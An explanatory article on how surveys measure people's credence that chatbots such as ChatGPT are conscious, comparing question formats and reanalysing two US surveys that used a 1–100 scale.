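# Measuring how likely people think it is that language models are conscious

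## What a credence about machine consciousness is

A language model is an AI system that developers train on text so that it can produce text. A chatbot is a language model that people talk to, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Chatbots write fluently and in the first person, and some users suspect that they have experiences. Survey researchers have tried to measure how common this suspicion is, some by asking whether a chatbot is conscious, yes or no, and others by asking how likely it is to be conscious. A sincere answer to the second question reports a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 100%. Someone with a credence of 0% is certain the claim is false, someone at 100% is certain it is true, and someone at 50% thinks it is equally likely to be true or false.

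Credences describe the people who hold them. Whether chatbots are conscious is a separate question and much harder to study. Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that nobody can currently settle it directly, because scientists have no generally accepted theory of consciousness. But researchers can use ordinary methods to find out to what degree people consider AI systems conscious, and why.

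### Thinking and feeling

The word "conscious" can mean awake, alert or self-aware, but the debate about AI is mostly about what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system is conscious in this sense if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) uses its own reader as an example. The reader sees the words on a screen, perhaps hears music, and feels the couch underneath, and each of these experiences feels like something. *Is AI Conscious?* (ScienceAlert, 2026) contrasts this with a camera, which registers the same light without seeing anything.

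Sentience is narrower than consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being could in principle be conscious without being sentient. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) describes creatures whose experiences are all neutral, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls Vulcans.

Intelligence is different from both phenomenal consciousness and sentience. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her dog died this morning and asks how to tell the children. The chatbot replies that it is so sorry. It uses the dog's name, recalls from earlier in the conversation that the younger child is four, suggests waiting until after school, and drafts a few sentences the child could follow. Judged from the outside, the reply shows memory, planning and reasoning. Whether there is anything it is like for the system to process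 her message is a question about phenomenal consciousness. Whether the news hurts, as "so sorry" would imply coming from a friend, is a question about sentience. She can, without contradiction, be thoroughly impressed by the advice and still think that nobody is sorry. The philosopher Susan Schneider goes further in *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness* (2026), allowing that even a superintelligence could be "experientially empty".

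Ordinary respondents make much the same distinction. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults in the summer of 2024 to what extent they thought ChatGPT was capable of each of 20 mental states, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Ten of the states concerned intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, and ten concerned what psychologists call experience, such as fear, guilt, hope and pleasure. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. When the researchers analysed which ratings rose and fell together, they found the same two groups, so the split reflects how people answer and not only how the researchers labelled the states. In a separate question, most respondents gave ChatGPT some chance of being conscious, and these ratings were more closely related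 to the ratings for experience than to those for intelligence.

Ratings like these are attributions. An attribution is a person's statement or rating that a system has a mental state, whether or not the person believes it. For example, someone who gives ChatGPT a high score for happiness may believe that it is happy or may be going along with a pretence. A credence is more specific, since it is a degree of belief.

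### Three people who answer "no"

Suppose a researcher asks Ana, Ben and Carla, "Is ChatGPT conscious?" and they must answer yes or no. Ana's credence that it is conscious is 0%, Ben's is 10% and Carla's is 45%. Each picks the answer that seems more likely to be right, so all three say no. The researcher accurately reports that nobody in the sample thinks ChatGPT is conscious, but the report leaves out that Ana is certain it isn't and Carla is nearly undecided.

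They would also respond very differently to new evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, puts it in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Carla's odds that ChatGPT is conscious are 45 to 55. A finding about 1.2 times as likely if ChatGPT is conscious as if it is not would bring her to even odds, and anything stronger would turn her "no" into a "yes". Ben starts at 1 to 9, so he would need a finding nine times as likely if ChatGPT is conscious as if it is not to reach even odds. Ana's odds are zero, and zero multiplied by anything is zero, so her credence, taken literally, means that no discovery could change her mind. Most people who write down a 0 probably don't mean something that strong.

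Yes-or-no questions can also miss large changes in a person's credence over time. If Ben's credence rose from 10% to 40% over a year, a pollster who asked him yes or no at the start and end of the year would find no change.

### Where the doubt lies

Two people can also arrive at the same credence by being unsure of different things.

A respondent may be unsure whether "conscious" covers anything that holds an intelligent conversation, or only things that feel. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) observes that specialists also switch between "consciousness", "sentience" and "phenomenal experience". Survey researchers can reduce respondents' doubt by supplying a definition. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, told respondents that subjective experience is "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", and gave seeing, hearing,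 pleasure and pain as examples. Some ambiguity remains because this definition covers both consciousness and sentience. A respondent who thinks a chatbot might perceive things but could never suffer can give only one answer.

Even once the meaning of "conscious" is fixed, people may not know which theory of consciousness is right. According to McClelland, the deepest split is between biological naturalists, who hold that consciousness is biological and doubt that machines can have it, and computational functionalists, who hold that what a system is made of does not matter and so take the possibility of conscious AI seriously. There are many finer divisions. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model that estimates the probability that a system is conscious under each of 13 theories and informal perspectives. The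 model then averages these estimates, giving more weight to the views that a small group of experts found more plausible. Even someone who accepts a single theory may be unsure whether a machine is conscious, because most theories began as accounts of human consciousness and it is unclear how strictly to apply their requirements to machines.

The remaining doubt is about the machine, since someone could be sure which theory of consciousness is right and still not know whether a given chatbot meets its conditions. Shiller and colleagues point out that AI developers do not fully understand the internal workings of their systems, and that outside researchers cannot inspect the latest models closely. Asking the chatbot is little help, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their inner lives, and companies then train them further on how to talk about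 themselves. When Comșa asked one of Google's models in March 2026 whether it was conscious, it said no. Comșa thinks this answer very probably reflects Google's training rather than self-assessment.

A survey that collects only an overall credence cannot separate doubt about which theory of consciousness is right from doubt about whether a language model meets the theory's conditions. Suppose Ben gives 70% to the view that only living things can be conscious and 30% to the view that the right computations are enough. ChatGPT cannot be conscious on the first view, and Ben thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it performs the computations required by the second. His overall credence is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × ⅓, or 10%. Dina is certain that the right computations are enough but gives only a 10% chance that ChatGPT performs them, so her credence is also 10%. If engineers then proved that ChatGPT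 does perform those computations, Dina's credence would rise to 100%, but Ben's would rise only to 30% because he would still doubt the theory.

Long and colleagues reason in the same way about whether AI systems will soon deserve moral consideration. They multiply the chance that sentience is enough to make a being matter morally, the chance that certain computations are enough for sentience, and the chance that AI systems will soon be able to perform those computations. If each chance is 25% and the three are independent, the product is about 2%. With the figures they find reasonable (90%, 50% and 50%), it is 22.5%. Moderate disagreement about each step becomes more than a tenfold disagreement about the conclusion, which is one reason to expect thoughtful people's credences to differ widely.

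### How small a chance matters

A person who has to say yes or no will usually switch from no to yes at around 50%. Proposals for protecting AI systems that might be sentient use a much lower threshold. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that people should take reasonable steps to avoid harming such a system, if those steps impose little burden, once the probability of sentience passes some threshold. People disagree about where to put that threshold. The philosopher Jonathan Birch declines to name a number and, McClelland reports, speaks of a chance it would be "irresponsible to ignore". The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long propose about 1 in 1,000 where the possible harm is severe. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) compares their figure with a less cautious threshold of 1% and a more cautious view that any chance above zero deserves some consideration.

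Ben and Carla meet all of those numerical thresholds, and Ana meets none. So the difference between 0% and 10% matters most for precaution, but answers to a yes-or-no question never show it.

The argument for such low thresholds is that even a small probability of consciousness can mean a large expected harm if there are billions of systems. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) frames the risk in terms of the probability that a type of system is conscious, the number of such systems, and how badly they might suffer. Long and colleagues accept that whether to ignore a chance of one in a hundred million is debatable, but they treat a 2% chance as comparable to the chance of another pandemic, which governments prepare for. They also warn that the opposite mistake does harm, because caring for machines that feel nothing takes care away from people and animals.

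Most people seem to want much better odds before they act. Dreksler and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers how confident they would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among the researchers, so even Carla's 45% falls short. The comparison is rough, because respondents answered on a confidence slider where 50% meant "somewhat confident", and they may not have been thinking in probabilities. Still, both medians are far above 1 in 1,000, and someone can grant a 5% chance of machine consciousness without agreeing that anything should be done about it.

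A more basic objection comes from McClelland, who doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of AI sentience well enough for a threshold to be useful, because the margin of error is too wide to say with confidence which side of the threshold a system falls on. Saying only that AI consciousness is possible does not help much, because, as *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues, people cannot work out how much precaution would be proportionate without some idea of how likely consciousness is. If that is right, public credences are poor evidence about whether chatbots are conscious, though they are still good evidence about what the public is likely to accept.

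Credences about machine consciousness have already influenced company policy. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a rule against "sustained and needless" cruelty toward Claude, which Elgan (2026) reported with open scorn in *Is AI conscious?*. The rule barely burdens users, and it makes sense only to someone who puts the chance that Claude can be harmed above zero.

People arguing in public have also moved toward expressing degrees of belief. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that Claude may be conscious, and ScienceAlert noted that he did not express certainty. He proposed that the longer and more rigorously a machine is questioned without failing, the more convinced we should be that it is conscious. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who quotes the essay at length in Why Evolution Is True's *Dawkins* (2026), objected that it conflates intelligent thought with consciousness.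 Dawkins had been less guarded in the conversations with Claude, telling it that it "bloody well" was conscious. When Hoskin asked him in November whether he still believed this, he answered "I don't know" (*Dawkins’s leap of faith*). His view would be hard to record as either a yes or a no. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), who argue against legal personhood for AI in *The Rights Monster*, also hedge, calling consciousness in current systems unlikely without dismissing artificial consciousness outright.

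A survey respondent who answers "10" may mean a one-in-ten chance or may be giving a low rating on a scale that doesn't measure probability, depending on how the researchers worded the question. The respondent may also not believe the answer, since someone can type 10 after guessing quickly, or with some other idea of consciousness in mind, and have no settled opinion about ChatGPT. What numbers do people give, and do AI researchers or people who use chatbots every day give different ones?

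## Question formats and what their numbers mean

Some widely reported figures on belief in chatbot consciousness come from a question that doesn't mention probability. Colombatto and colleagues asked people to rate ChatGPT's capacity for phenomenal consciousness from 1 to 100, where 1 meant "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and 100 meant "clearly has conscious experiences". This is a bipolar scale, meaning its ends stand for opposite verdicts, and respondents had to decide for themselves what the numbers in between meant.

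### What a 30 can mean

Suppose that Elif, Farid and Greta each answer 30.

Elif thinks there is a 30% chance that ChatGPT has experiences as full as a person's, and a 70% chance that it has none. Farid is sure that ChatGPT is conscious, but only faintly, like someone drifting off to sleep. Greta has a weak hunch that ChatGPT might be conscious. She finds 1 too harsh and 50 too generous, so she picks a number between them without having a specific probability or amount of consciousness in mind.

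Only Elif's 30 is a credence. Farid's credence that ChatGPT is conscious is 100%, so an analyst who reads his answer as a probability will wrongly conclude that he doubts it. Some theories of consciousness allow for his view. In integrated information theory, for example, consciousness is a quantity, and even a very simple system can have a little.

The scale's labels fit both Elif's and Farid's readings. "Clearly" describes how certain or obvious something is, which suits Elif. But the line from "does not have" to "has" can also be pictured as running from empty to full, as Farid does. People who report the results have understood the scale both ways. A University of Waterloo press release about an earlier survey that used the same scale said two-thirds of people thought tools like ChatGPT had "some degree of consciousness". According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models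 have 'conscious experiences'*, which covered the same survey, 100 meant "absolute confidence" that ChatGPT was conscious and 1 meant absolute confidence that it was not. Colombatto and colleagues describe everyone who answered above 1 as granting "some possibility" of consciousness and then, in the caption to the same figure, people with higher ratings as attributing "higher levels" of it.

The floor answer, the lowest a scale allows, is easier to interpret. Researchers usually read it as a flat denial, which fits both Elif's way of using the scale and Farid's. A small problem is that this scale starts at 1, not 0, so a respondent who treats it as a percentage and thinks the chance is 1% will give the same answer as someone who rules consciousness out.

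### Ratings of many faculties

Colombatto and colleagues also collected 20 mental-state ratings on a scale from "not at all" to "very much", labels that describe an amount. An intermediate rating is easy to interpret for planning, since people and machines can plan more or less well. It is harder to interpret for guilt, where a 20 could mean a little guilt or a small chance of guilt. Ratings like these are good for showing what kind of mind people imagine, such as one that reasons well and feels nothing, but they are a poor guide to people's credence.

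Dreksler and colleagues asked about eight faculties, including self-awareness, emotions and free will, without asking for amounts. Respondents chose when each faculty would first have a better than even chance of existing in some AI system. The options were 2024, 2034, 2100 or later, and never. The survey ran in May 2024, so someone who chose 2024 for emotions was reporting a credence above 50% that some AI system already had them. The options were coarse, so a respondent who expected self-aware AI around 2060 had to choose between 2034 and 2100 or later, both decades off.

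### Likelihood from 1 to 5, and yes or no

Other researchers use the word "likelihood" but don't ask for a percentage. *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) had 123 people in South Korea read 99 passages written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and rate how conscious each passage made the model seem. They then rated the overall likelihood that the model had subjective consciousness, from 1 to 5.

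Farid should answer 5 here, because he has no doubt that the model is conscious, even if only faintly. The word "likelihood" therefore separates him from Elif, provided that both take it literally. But the steps on the scale have no fixed size, so a 2 could mean 5% or 35%. This affects how to interpret the count by Kang and colleagues, who treat all 112 people who answered 2 or higher as indicating that AI could be conscious in some way. Of these, 18 chose 2, one step above "completely unlikely", and 37 chose the midpoint.

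They also change how they describe the question, from the likelihood that Claude 3 Opus is conscious to the likelihood that AI could be. Many people would answer these questions differently. For example, someone might be sure that no current chatbot is conscious but also sure that a machine could be.

The same shift can change what a yes-or-no question measures. To say yes to "Is ChatGPT conscious?", a person normally needs a credence above 50%. Dreksler and colleagues asked the AI researchers in their survey only whether there was "a possibility" that AI systems able to suffer "could at any point in the future become reality". Anyone with a credence above zero can say yes to that. The share of people who said yes could therefore be the share who find machine consciousness probable in one survey and the share who have not ruled it out in another.

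Some pollsters add "not sure" as a third option. This gives someone like Carla, whose credence was 45%, a better answer, but people who have never thought about the matter also choose it, as do people with a credence of 10% who dislike giving a flat no. A large "not sure" group shows that many people hesitate to commit, but their credences may not be near the middle.

### The percent-chance question

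In a percent-chance question, respondents give the probability of a claim as a number from 0 to 100%. Dreksler and colleagues asked one group of respondents three such questions. They asked how likely it was "that an AI system exists in 2024 (today) that has subjective experience", and asked the same about 2034 and 2100. Beforehand, they explained that the numbers stood for probabilities.

Farid's reading is hard to reconcile with these instructions. If ChatGPT has any experience, an AI system with subjective experience exists, so Farid should answer 100% and Elif 30%. The table shows how the three would answer in each format if they took the wording literally.

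| Format | Elif (30% chance of full consciousness) | Farid (sure of faint consciousness) | Greta (a weak hunch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 scale from "clearly does not have" to "clearly has" | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Likelihood from 1 to 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Yes or no | No | Yes | No |
| Yes, no or not sure | No or not sure | Yes | Not sure |
| Percent chance that it is conscious now | 30% | 100% | Any low number |
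| Year in which the chance reaches 50% | A future year | A past year | A guess |

Asking for a probability prevents the analyst's mistake about Farid, but not about Greta. She will type a number if a survey requires one, and if she types 30, her answer will look the same as Elif's.

The fixed-date question is also broader than the ChatGPT question, because it covers any AI system with subjective experience, including an unreleased model in a laboratory. A person's credence that some AI system is conscious cannot coherently be lower than their credence that ChatGPT is, but it could be much higher, such as 10% for some AI system and 1% for ChatGPT. A researcher who compared the two figures between surveys might therefore mistake a difference in the question for a difference in opinion.

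### Why economists began asking for percentages

Economists faced a similar choice of formats decades earlier. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes their older practice of inferring people's expectations from their choices. But many combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same choice. A man who buys no insurance for long-term care may think he will never need care, or he may expect to need it and be short of money. Likewise, a woman who says "please" to a chatbot may give it a 10% chance of being conscious, or she may just be polite. Manski recommended measuring people's subjective probabilities directly.

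Asking people yes or no would also have been direct, but it would not have shown how unsure they were. Manski's *Probabilistic Polling* makes this objection to standard polling questions about whether people will vote and for whom. Suppose that 100 people each see a 60% chance that they will vote for the incumbent. Asked whether they will, all 100 say yes, and a naive pollster predicts 100 votes. If the pollster instead asks for percentages and averages them, the prediction is 60 votes.

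Words such as "likely" do not solve the problem, because they imply probabilities without stating them. Delavande and Manski quote the pollster Mark Mellman, who wrote that "likely" and "unlikely" are "probability statements". If a likely voter has an 80% chance of voting and an unlikely voter has a 20% chance, a pollster who discards the unlikely voters excludes the 20% of them who will vote.

People proved willing to answer in percentages. Dominitz and Manski (1994), in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations*, reported on a national telephone survey in which interviewers asked Americans for "the percent chance (or what are the chances out of 100)" of given outcomes for their household income over the coming year. The US Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, has included probability questions since it began in 1992. According to *Tail and Center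 Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, each round contains about 25 to 35 such questions, which have consistently used a scale from 0 to 100 since 2002.

The part of this case that applies to machine consciousness is the argument about expression, because a person at 10% and a person at 45% should both be able to say so. The argument about prediction does not apply. Each voter's percentage is about that voter's own behaviour, so the average forecasts a share of the vote. Credences about whether ChatGPT is conscious are all about the same fact, so an average of 20% does not mean that ChatGPT is one-fifth conscious, and it does not forecast a share of anything. Researchers also cannot wait and see who was right, as they can with incomes and elections.

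Even when a question is about income, people may not have well-defined probabilities or may not report them accurately. Manski (2017) discusses work that raises both doubts in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, and also records that economists have gradually lost their inhibition about asking survey respondents for probabilities. The doubts should be greater for questions about whether language models are conscious, because most people have more practice thinking about next year's income than about the inner life of a chatbot.

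### Leaving out "never"

Dreksler and colleagues gave their other respondents a fixed-probability question, which reverses the percent-chance question by giving a probability and having respondents supply the year. They asked "In what year do you think it is 50% likely" that an AI system with subjective experience will exist, and asked the same for 10% and 90%. Respondents typed the year into a box that accepted nothing before 1950 and had no option for "never".

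That makes the question unanswerable for many people. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. Then the chance that one will exist by any given year cannot exceed 75%, so they cannot name a year when it reaches 90%. Someone who puts the chance of "never" at 70% cannot name a year for 50% either.

Everyone in the survey, whichever version they had seen, also gave the probability "that an AI system with subjective experience will never exist". The median answer among the public was 25%. At least half of the public respondents gave such a system at most a 75% chance of ever existing, so they could not truthfully name a year by which that chance would reach 90%. At least a quarter answered 70% or more, so they could not truthfully name a year for 50% either.

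They entered years anyway, and the effect appears at high probabilities. Members of the public asked for the year when the probability would reach 90% gave a median of 2075, but those asked for the probability for 2100 gave a median of only 60%. The gap was smaller among AI researchers, whose medians were 2100 and 70%. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made these forecasts earlier and less reliable. The two versions of the question agree much better around 50%, where the study found no significant difference.

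People who wanted to answer "never" may have typed a very distant year instead. The public's median year for 50% was 2050 but the mean was 2179, which indicates that some answers were centuries away. The researchers excluded any year of 9999 or later. This is reasonable, since one such answer can greatly distort the mean, but it may have removed some of the firmest sceptics.

They also excluded people who gave lower probabilities for later years, such as a lower one for 2100 than for 2034. The instructions described an event having happened "by a certain year", and on that wording the probability cannot fall for later years. But the questions asked whether such a system will exist in 2100, so someone who expected conscious AI by 2034 and a worldwide ban afterwards could sensibly give a lower number for the later date.

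### Fitting a curve to three answers

One group of respondents gave three probabilities and the other gave three years. To compare the two groups, Dreksler and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve of rising probability over time and found the year when it crossed 50%.

Earlier studies had often used a gamma distribution for this, a standard curve whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. Two numbers are usually too few to make a curve pass through three points, so the fitted curve misstated what people had said. Dreksler and colleagues had planned to use it too and changed their minds for this reason. Their first choice became the metalog distribution, a more flexible curve. In its three-term form, with years bounded below at 0, the year in which the probability reaches p is

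year = exp(a + b × L + c × (p − 0.5) × L), where L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Three answers give three equations, which determine a, b and c. For example, the AI researchers' median answers were 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. At 50%, L is zero, so a is the logarithm of 2050, or about 7.626. The other two answers then give b ≈ 0.0077 and c ≈ 0.0081. With these values, the formula can estimate dates for probabilities that the question didn't include, such as about 2037 for 25% and about 2072 for 75%.

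Some sets of answers don't produce a usable curve. The formula can give a higher probability for an earlier year than for a later one, and its logarithm has no finite value at exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore accepted a metalog curve only if it came within one year of all of the person's answers, which it did for 812 people (66%). For the rest, they tried up to three other kinds of curve in turn and kept the first that fitted closely enough. They found no such curve for 109 people (about 9%) and left them out of the comparisons that relied on curves.

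All four kinds of curve are also ordinary probability distributions, so they eventually approach 100% and leave no room for "never". Suppose a respondent gives 5% for 2024, 10% for 2034 and 30% for 2100, and puts the chance of "never" at 70%. These answers are consistent if the probability stops rising at 30%. But a fitted curve will keep rising after 2100 and eventually cross 50%, which yields a "median forecast" for something the respondent thinks will probably never happen. A curve that levels off at 100% minus the person's "never" answer would avoid this. Since the curves used don't do this, the fitted dates are best read alongside the answers about "never".

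### A firm 20% and a vague one

A percentage also doesn't show how much a person thinks their estimate could change, whatever dates the question uses. Suppose Hana and Ivo both put the chance that ChatGPT is conscious at 20%. Hana has followed the debate for years and would be surprised if another month of reading moved her estimate below 15% or above 25%. Ivo has just started thinking about the question and would not be surprised if his estimate were 2% or 60% by the end of the week.

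Hana and Ivo differ in second-order confidence, which is how sure a person is of their own estimate. It is easy to confuse with the estimate itself, but someone can be very confident that the chance is tiny, and someone else can say 80% while admitting they have almost nothing to go on. A survey that records only "20%" can't distinguish Hana from Ivo. If both answered 40% a year later, the change would be informative about Hana but hardly informative about Ivo.

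After the forecasts, Dreksler and colleagues asked "Overall, how confident are you in your above estimates", with a slider from "not at all confident" (0%) to "completely confident" (100%). The public and the AI researchers were both near the middle, at "somewhat confident". This is a reason to treat the forecasts with caution, but the measure is rough. The question covered all of a person's estimates together, so a respondent who was sure about 2024 but very unsure about 2100 had to give one answer for both. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because we can't tell whether a person who is 52% confident in an estimate of 20% would also accept 10% or 50%.

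When people answer with a range, its width shows how firm their estimate is, in the same units as the estimate. Hana's "15 to 25%", for example, is a firmer estimate than Ivo's "2 to 60%".

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Precise or imprecise probabilities?*, asked older Americans in the Health and Retirement Study for the percent chance that they would develop dementia late in life. Interviewers first recorded a single number, as is usual, then asked whether it was exact or had been rounded or approximated. Respondents who had rounded or approximated could replace it with an exact figure or a range. Nearly half of the respondents had imprecise probabilities of dementia, and a single number would not have shown this.

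Giustinelli and colleagues also found that, after the follow-up questions, people who had rounded or approximated tended to lower their small probabilities and raise their large ones. If people do the same when asked about chatbots, some who first answer 5% or 10% think the probability is lower than that. This would matter a good deal for the precautionary thresholds in the previous section. Anyone who answers in whole percentages is already unable to express the threshold that Sebo and Long propose, 1 in 1,000, and has to choose between 0% and 1%, which is ten times too high.

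Another of their results suggests a way to find out why a range is wide. Far fewer people gave imprecise probabilities of needing long-term care when the interviewer asked them to suppose they knew whether they would develop dementia, so much of their imprecision about care came from uncertainty about dementia. A survey on chatbots could similarly ask people to suppose that the right computations are enough for consciousness. If Ivo's range shrank from "2 to 60%" to "50 to 60%", most of his doubt would be about that theory rather than the chatbot.

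Ranges are harder to analyse than single numbers. "0 to 60%" and "25 to 35%" have the same midpoint, so averaging midpoints would discard the information about how wide each range is. It is better to report, for example, how many people's whole range lies below 10% and how many people's range includes 50%. Ranges also let people who have no idea answer truthfully, with "0 to 100%". Asking for a single number pushes them towards a guess or towards 50%, which some respondents probably use to mean that they don't know (Gouret, 2015).

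### Asking for the chance and then the amount

None of this yet measures what Farid believes. The percent-chance question correctly records him at 100%, but it drops the part of his view that he would probably stress, which is that there is very little consciousness there. Researchers could capture both parts by asking two questions in order:

1. What is the percent chance that ChatGPT has any subjective experience at all?
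2. Suppose that it does. How much would it have, from 1 (barely any) to 100 (as much as a person who is fully awake)?

Elif answers 30% and then 100, while Farid answers 100% and then 30. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 30 for both, which is one way a single scale could give them the same score. Greta still needs to give a range for the chance, and an answer of "5 to 60%" clearly distinguishes her from Elif.

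Strong evidence that ChatGPT had no experiences would confirm what Elif already suspects but overturn what Farid believes. They would also think about precaution differently. Elif thinks there is probably nobody to protect, but that a great deal is at stake if there is. Farid is sure there is somebody to protect, but thinks ChatGPT experiences rather little.

The question about amount would need to specify whether "less" experience means dimmer experiences or fewer kinds of them. People who answer 0% to the question about chance may also refuse to suppose, for the question about amount, that the model has any experience. But researchers could easily ask both questions of people who had just used the 1–100 scale, then check whether those ratings followed the answers about chance, the answers about amount, or neither.

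## What two ChatGPT surveys found, and how "most people" was counted

Two surveys asked Americans about ChatGPT using the 1–100 scale. The psychologist Clara Colombatto and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming ran the first in July 2023, and 67% of respondents answered above 1. They repeated the question in the summer of 2024 with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, and 57% did. Both papers describe those who answered above 1 as granting "some possibility" that ChatGPT is conscious. Journalists reported the first result as showing that most people think ChatGPT *is* conscious, and some academic papers now repeat that claim.

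### The 2023 survey

Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 US residents who roughly matched the population in age and gender (McKenzie, 2024, *Tool or conscious entity?*). A third of them gave the lowest possible rating. The mean rating was 25.6, and *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) reports a median of 16.

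Many respondents had never used ChatGPT. According to *Perceiving Minds*, a set of lecture slides by Colombatto (2024), 57% of the sample had used it at least once, 40% had heard of it but never used it, and 3% had never heard of it.

Respondents also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 65 mental states. They rated communication highest and hunger lowest, and rated seeing and hearing above every emotion on the list. The consciousness ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the experience ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation with the intelligence ratings was 0.03, so respondents who thought ChatGPT was very intelligent were about as likely as anyone else to think it was conscious. This is decent evidence that most people took the question to be about feeling rather than intelligence, though it doesn't show what they meant by a particular number.

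### The 2024 survey

For the second survey, Colombatto and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 410 after exclusions. Of these, 175 (42.7%) gave the lowest rating, 1. Ratings ranged from 1 to 100, with a mean of 21.5, a median of 6 and a standard deviation of 27.7. The distribution was very lopsided. No rating could be more than 20.5 points below the mean, so a standard deviation this large has to come from a long tail of high ratings.

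The mean for consciousness is well below the 59 that the same people gave for intelligence, but nearly double the 12 they gave for experience. One possible reason is that the ten experience items were all emotions or other pleasant or unpleasant feelings, such as guilt, relief and enjoyment. A respondent who thought ChatGPT might perceive things without caring about them could rate it low on all ten and somewhat higher on consciousness. Seeing and hearing ranked high in the 2023 ratings, which fits this explanation. People may also have used the two scales differently, since only the consciousness scale had "clearly" at both ends.

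### Two true descriptions of the same answers

In the 2024 survey, 57% of respondents granted some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious, and half answered 6 or less out of 100. Someone who read only the first figure would think that the American public was open to the idea, while someone who read only the second would think it was dismissive.

About 30 people count towards both the 57% and the half who gave very low ratings. Half of the sample is 205 people, and 175 of those answered 1, so roughly 30 others must have answered between 2 and 6. If the researchers had counted only answers above 6, instead of all answers above 1, they would have had no majority to report. The 2023 majority depends less on the cutoff, because the median was 16 and a cutoff as high as about 15 would still have left a majority.

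It also helps to look separately at the people above the floor. Everyone at the floor contributes exactly 1 to the average, so

mean above the floor = (overall mean − share at the floor) ÷ (1 − share at the floor)

Among people who granted ChatGPT any consciousness at all, the average rating was about 37 in 2024, from (21.51 − 0.427) ÷ 0.573, and about 38 in 2023, from (25.56 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67. Both averages are below the midpoint of the scale. If these people had all meant their ratings as probabilities, they would have put the chance that ChatGPT was conscious at a little over one in three, on average.

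### How many people answered above 50

If a rating above the midpoint counts as a "yes", then most people said yes only if more than half of the ratings were above 50. Colombatto and colleagues don't report that share for 2024, but their mean sets an upper limit on it.

To fit as many people as possible above 50 without pushing up the mean, give each of them the lowest whole number that qualifies, 51, and give everyone else a 1. If *s* is the share of people above 50, the mean will be

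1 × (1 − s) + 51 × s = 1 + 50s

Any other set of answers with the same number of people above 50 gives a higher mean. The actual mean was 21.51, so 1 + 50s can be at most 21.51, and s can be at most 20.51 ÷ 50, or 41%. The same calculation for 2023 gives 24.56 ÷ 50, or 49%. So fewer than half of the respondents in each survey answered above the midpoint.

| | July 2023 | July–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
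| Respondents | 300 | 410 |
| Floor answer | 33% | 43% |
| Any answer above the floor | 67% | 57% |
| Median | 16 | 6 |
| Mean | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Mean of those above the floor | about 38 | about 37 |
| Highest possible share above 50, given the mean | 49% | 41% |

These ceilings are generous because they assume a very odd pattern of answers. For 2024, taking the median and standard deviation into account lowers the ceiling to about 35%. The median was 6, so half of the sample answered 6 or more, which accounts for some of the total. The standard deviation was 27.7, so some people must have answered near 100, and each of them accounts for about as much of the total as two people who answered 51.

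The standard deviation also sets a minimum for how many people answered above 50. If nobody had, the standard deviation could not have been larger than about 24. It was 27.7, so at least 4% of the sample must have answered above 50. The published figures therefore allow for anywhere from about 18 to about 145 such people.

That is a wide range, but the patterns of answers at its two ends are nearly identical. At the low end, 18 people answer 100 and 129 answer exactly 50. At the high end, 17 people answer 100 and 128 answer 51. In both cases everyone else answers 6 or lower. Real answers are surely more scattered than this, but the example shows how much the share "above 50" can depend on people who answer exactly 50, some of whom probably mean they have no idea. A count of answers above 50 is hard to interpret without a separate count of the 50s. Anyone could get both counts from the raw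 data, which Colombatto and colleagues have posted publicly.

### Did opinion change between the surveys?

The share of people above the floor fell by about 10 percentage points in 13 months. The usual test for a difference between two shares compares the gap with the amount by which samples of this size tend to differ by chance. Pooling the surveys, 61.4% of all respondents answered above 1, which gives

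standard error = √(0.614 × 0.386 × (1/300 + 1/410)) ≈ 0.037

The gap is 0.097, so z = 0.097 ÷ 0.037, or about 2.6. If the true share had been the same both times, random samples would produce a gap at least this large less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 2 to 17 percentage points.

The evidence for a drop in the mean is weaker. The 2024 mean was 4 points lower than the 2023 mean. If the 2023 ratings were about as spread out as the 2024 ones, that is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the conventional cut-off of 1.96. About 3.5 of the 4 points come from the larger share of people who gave the lowest rating, 1, in 2024, since people who answered above 1 gave nearly the same average rating both times.

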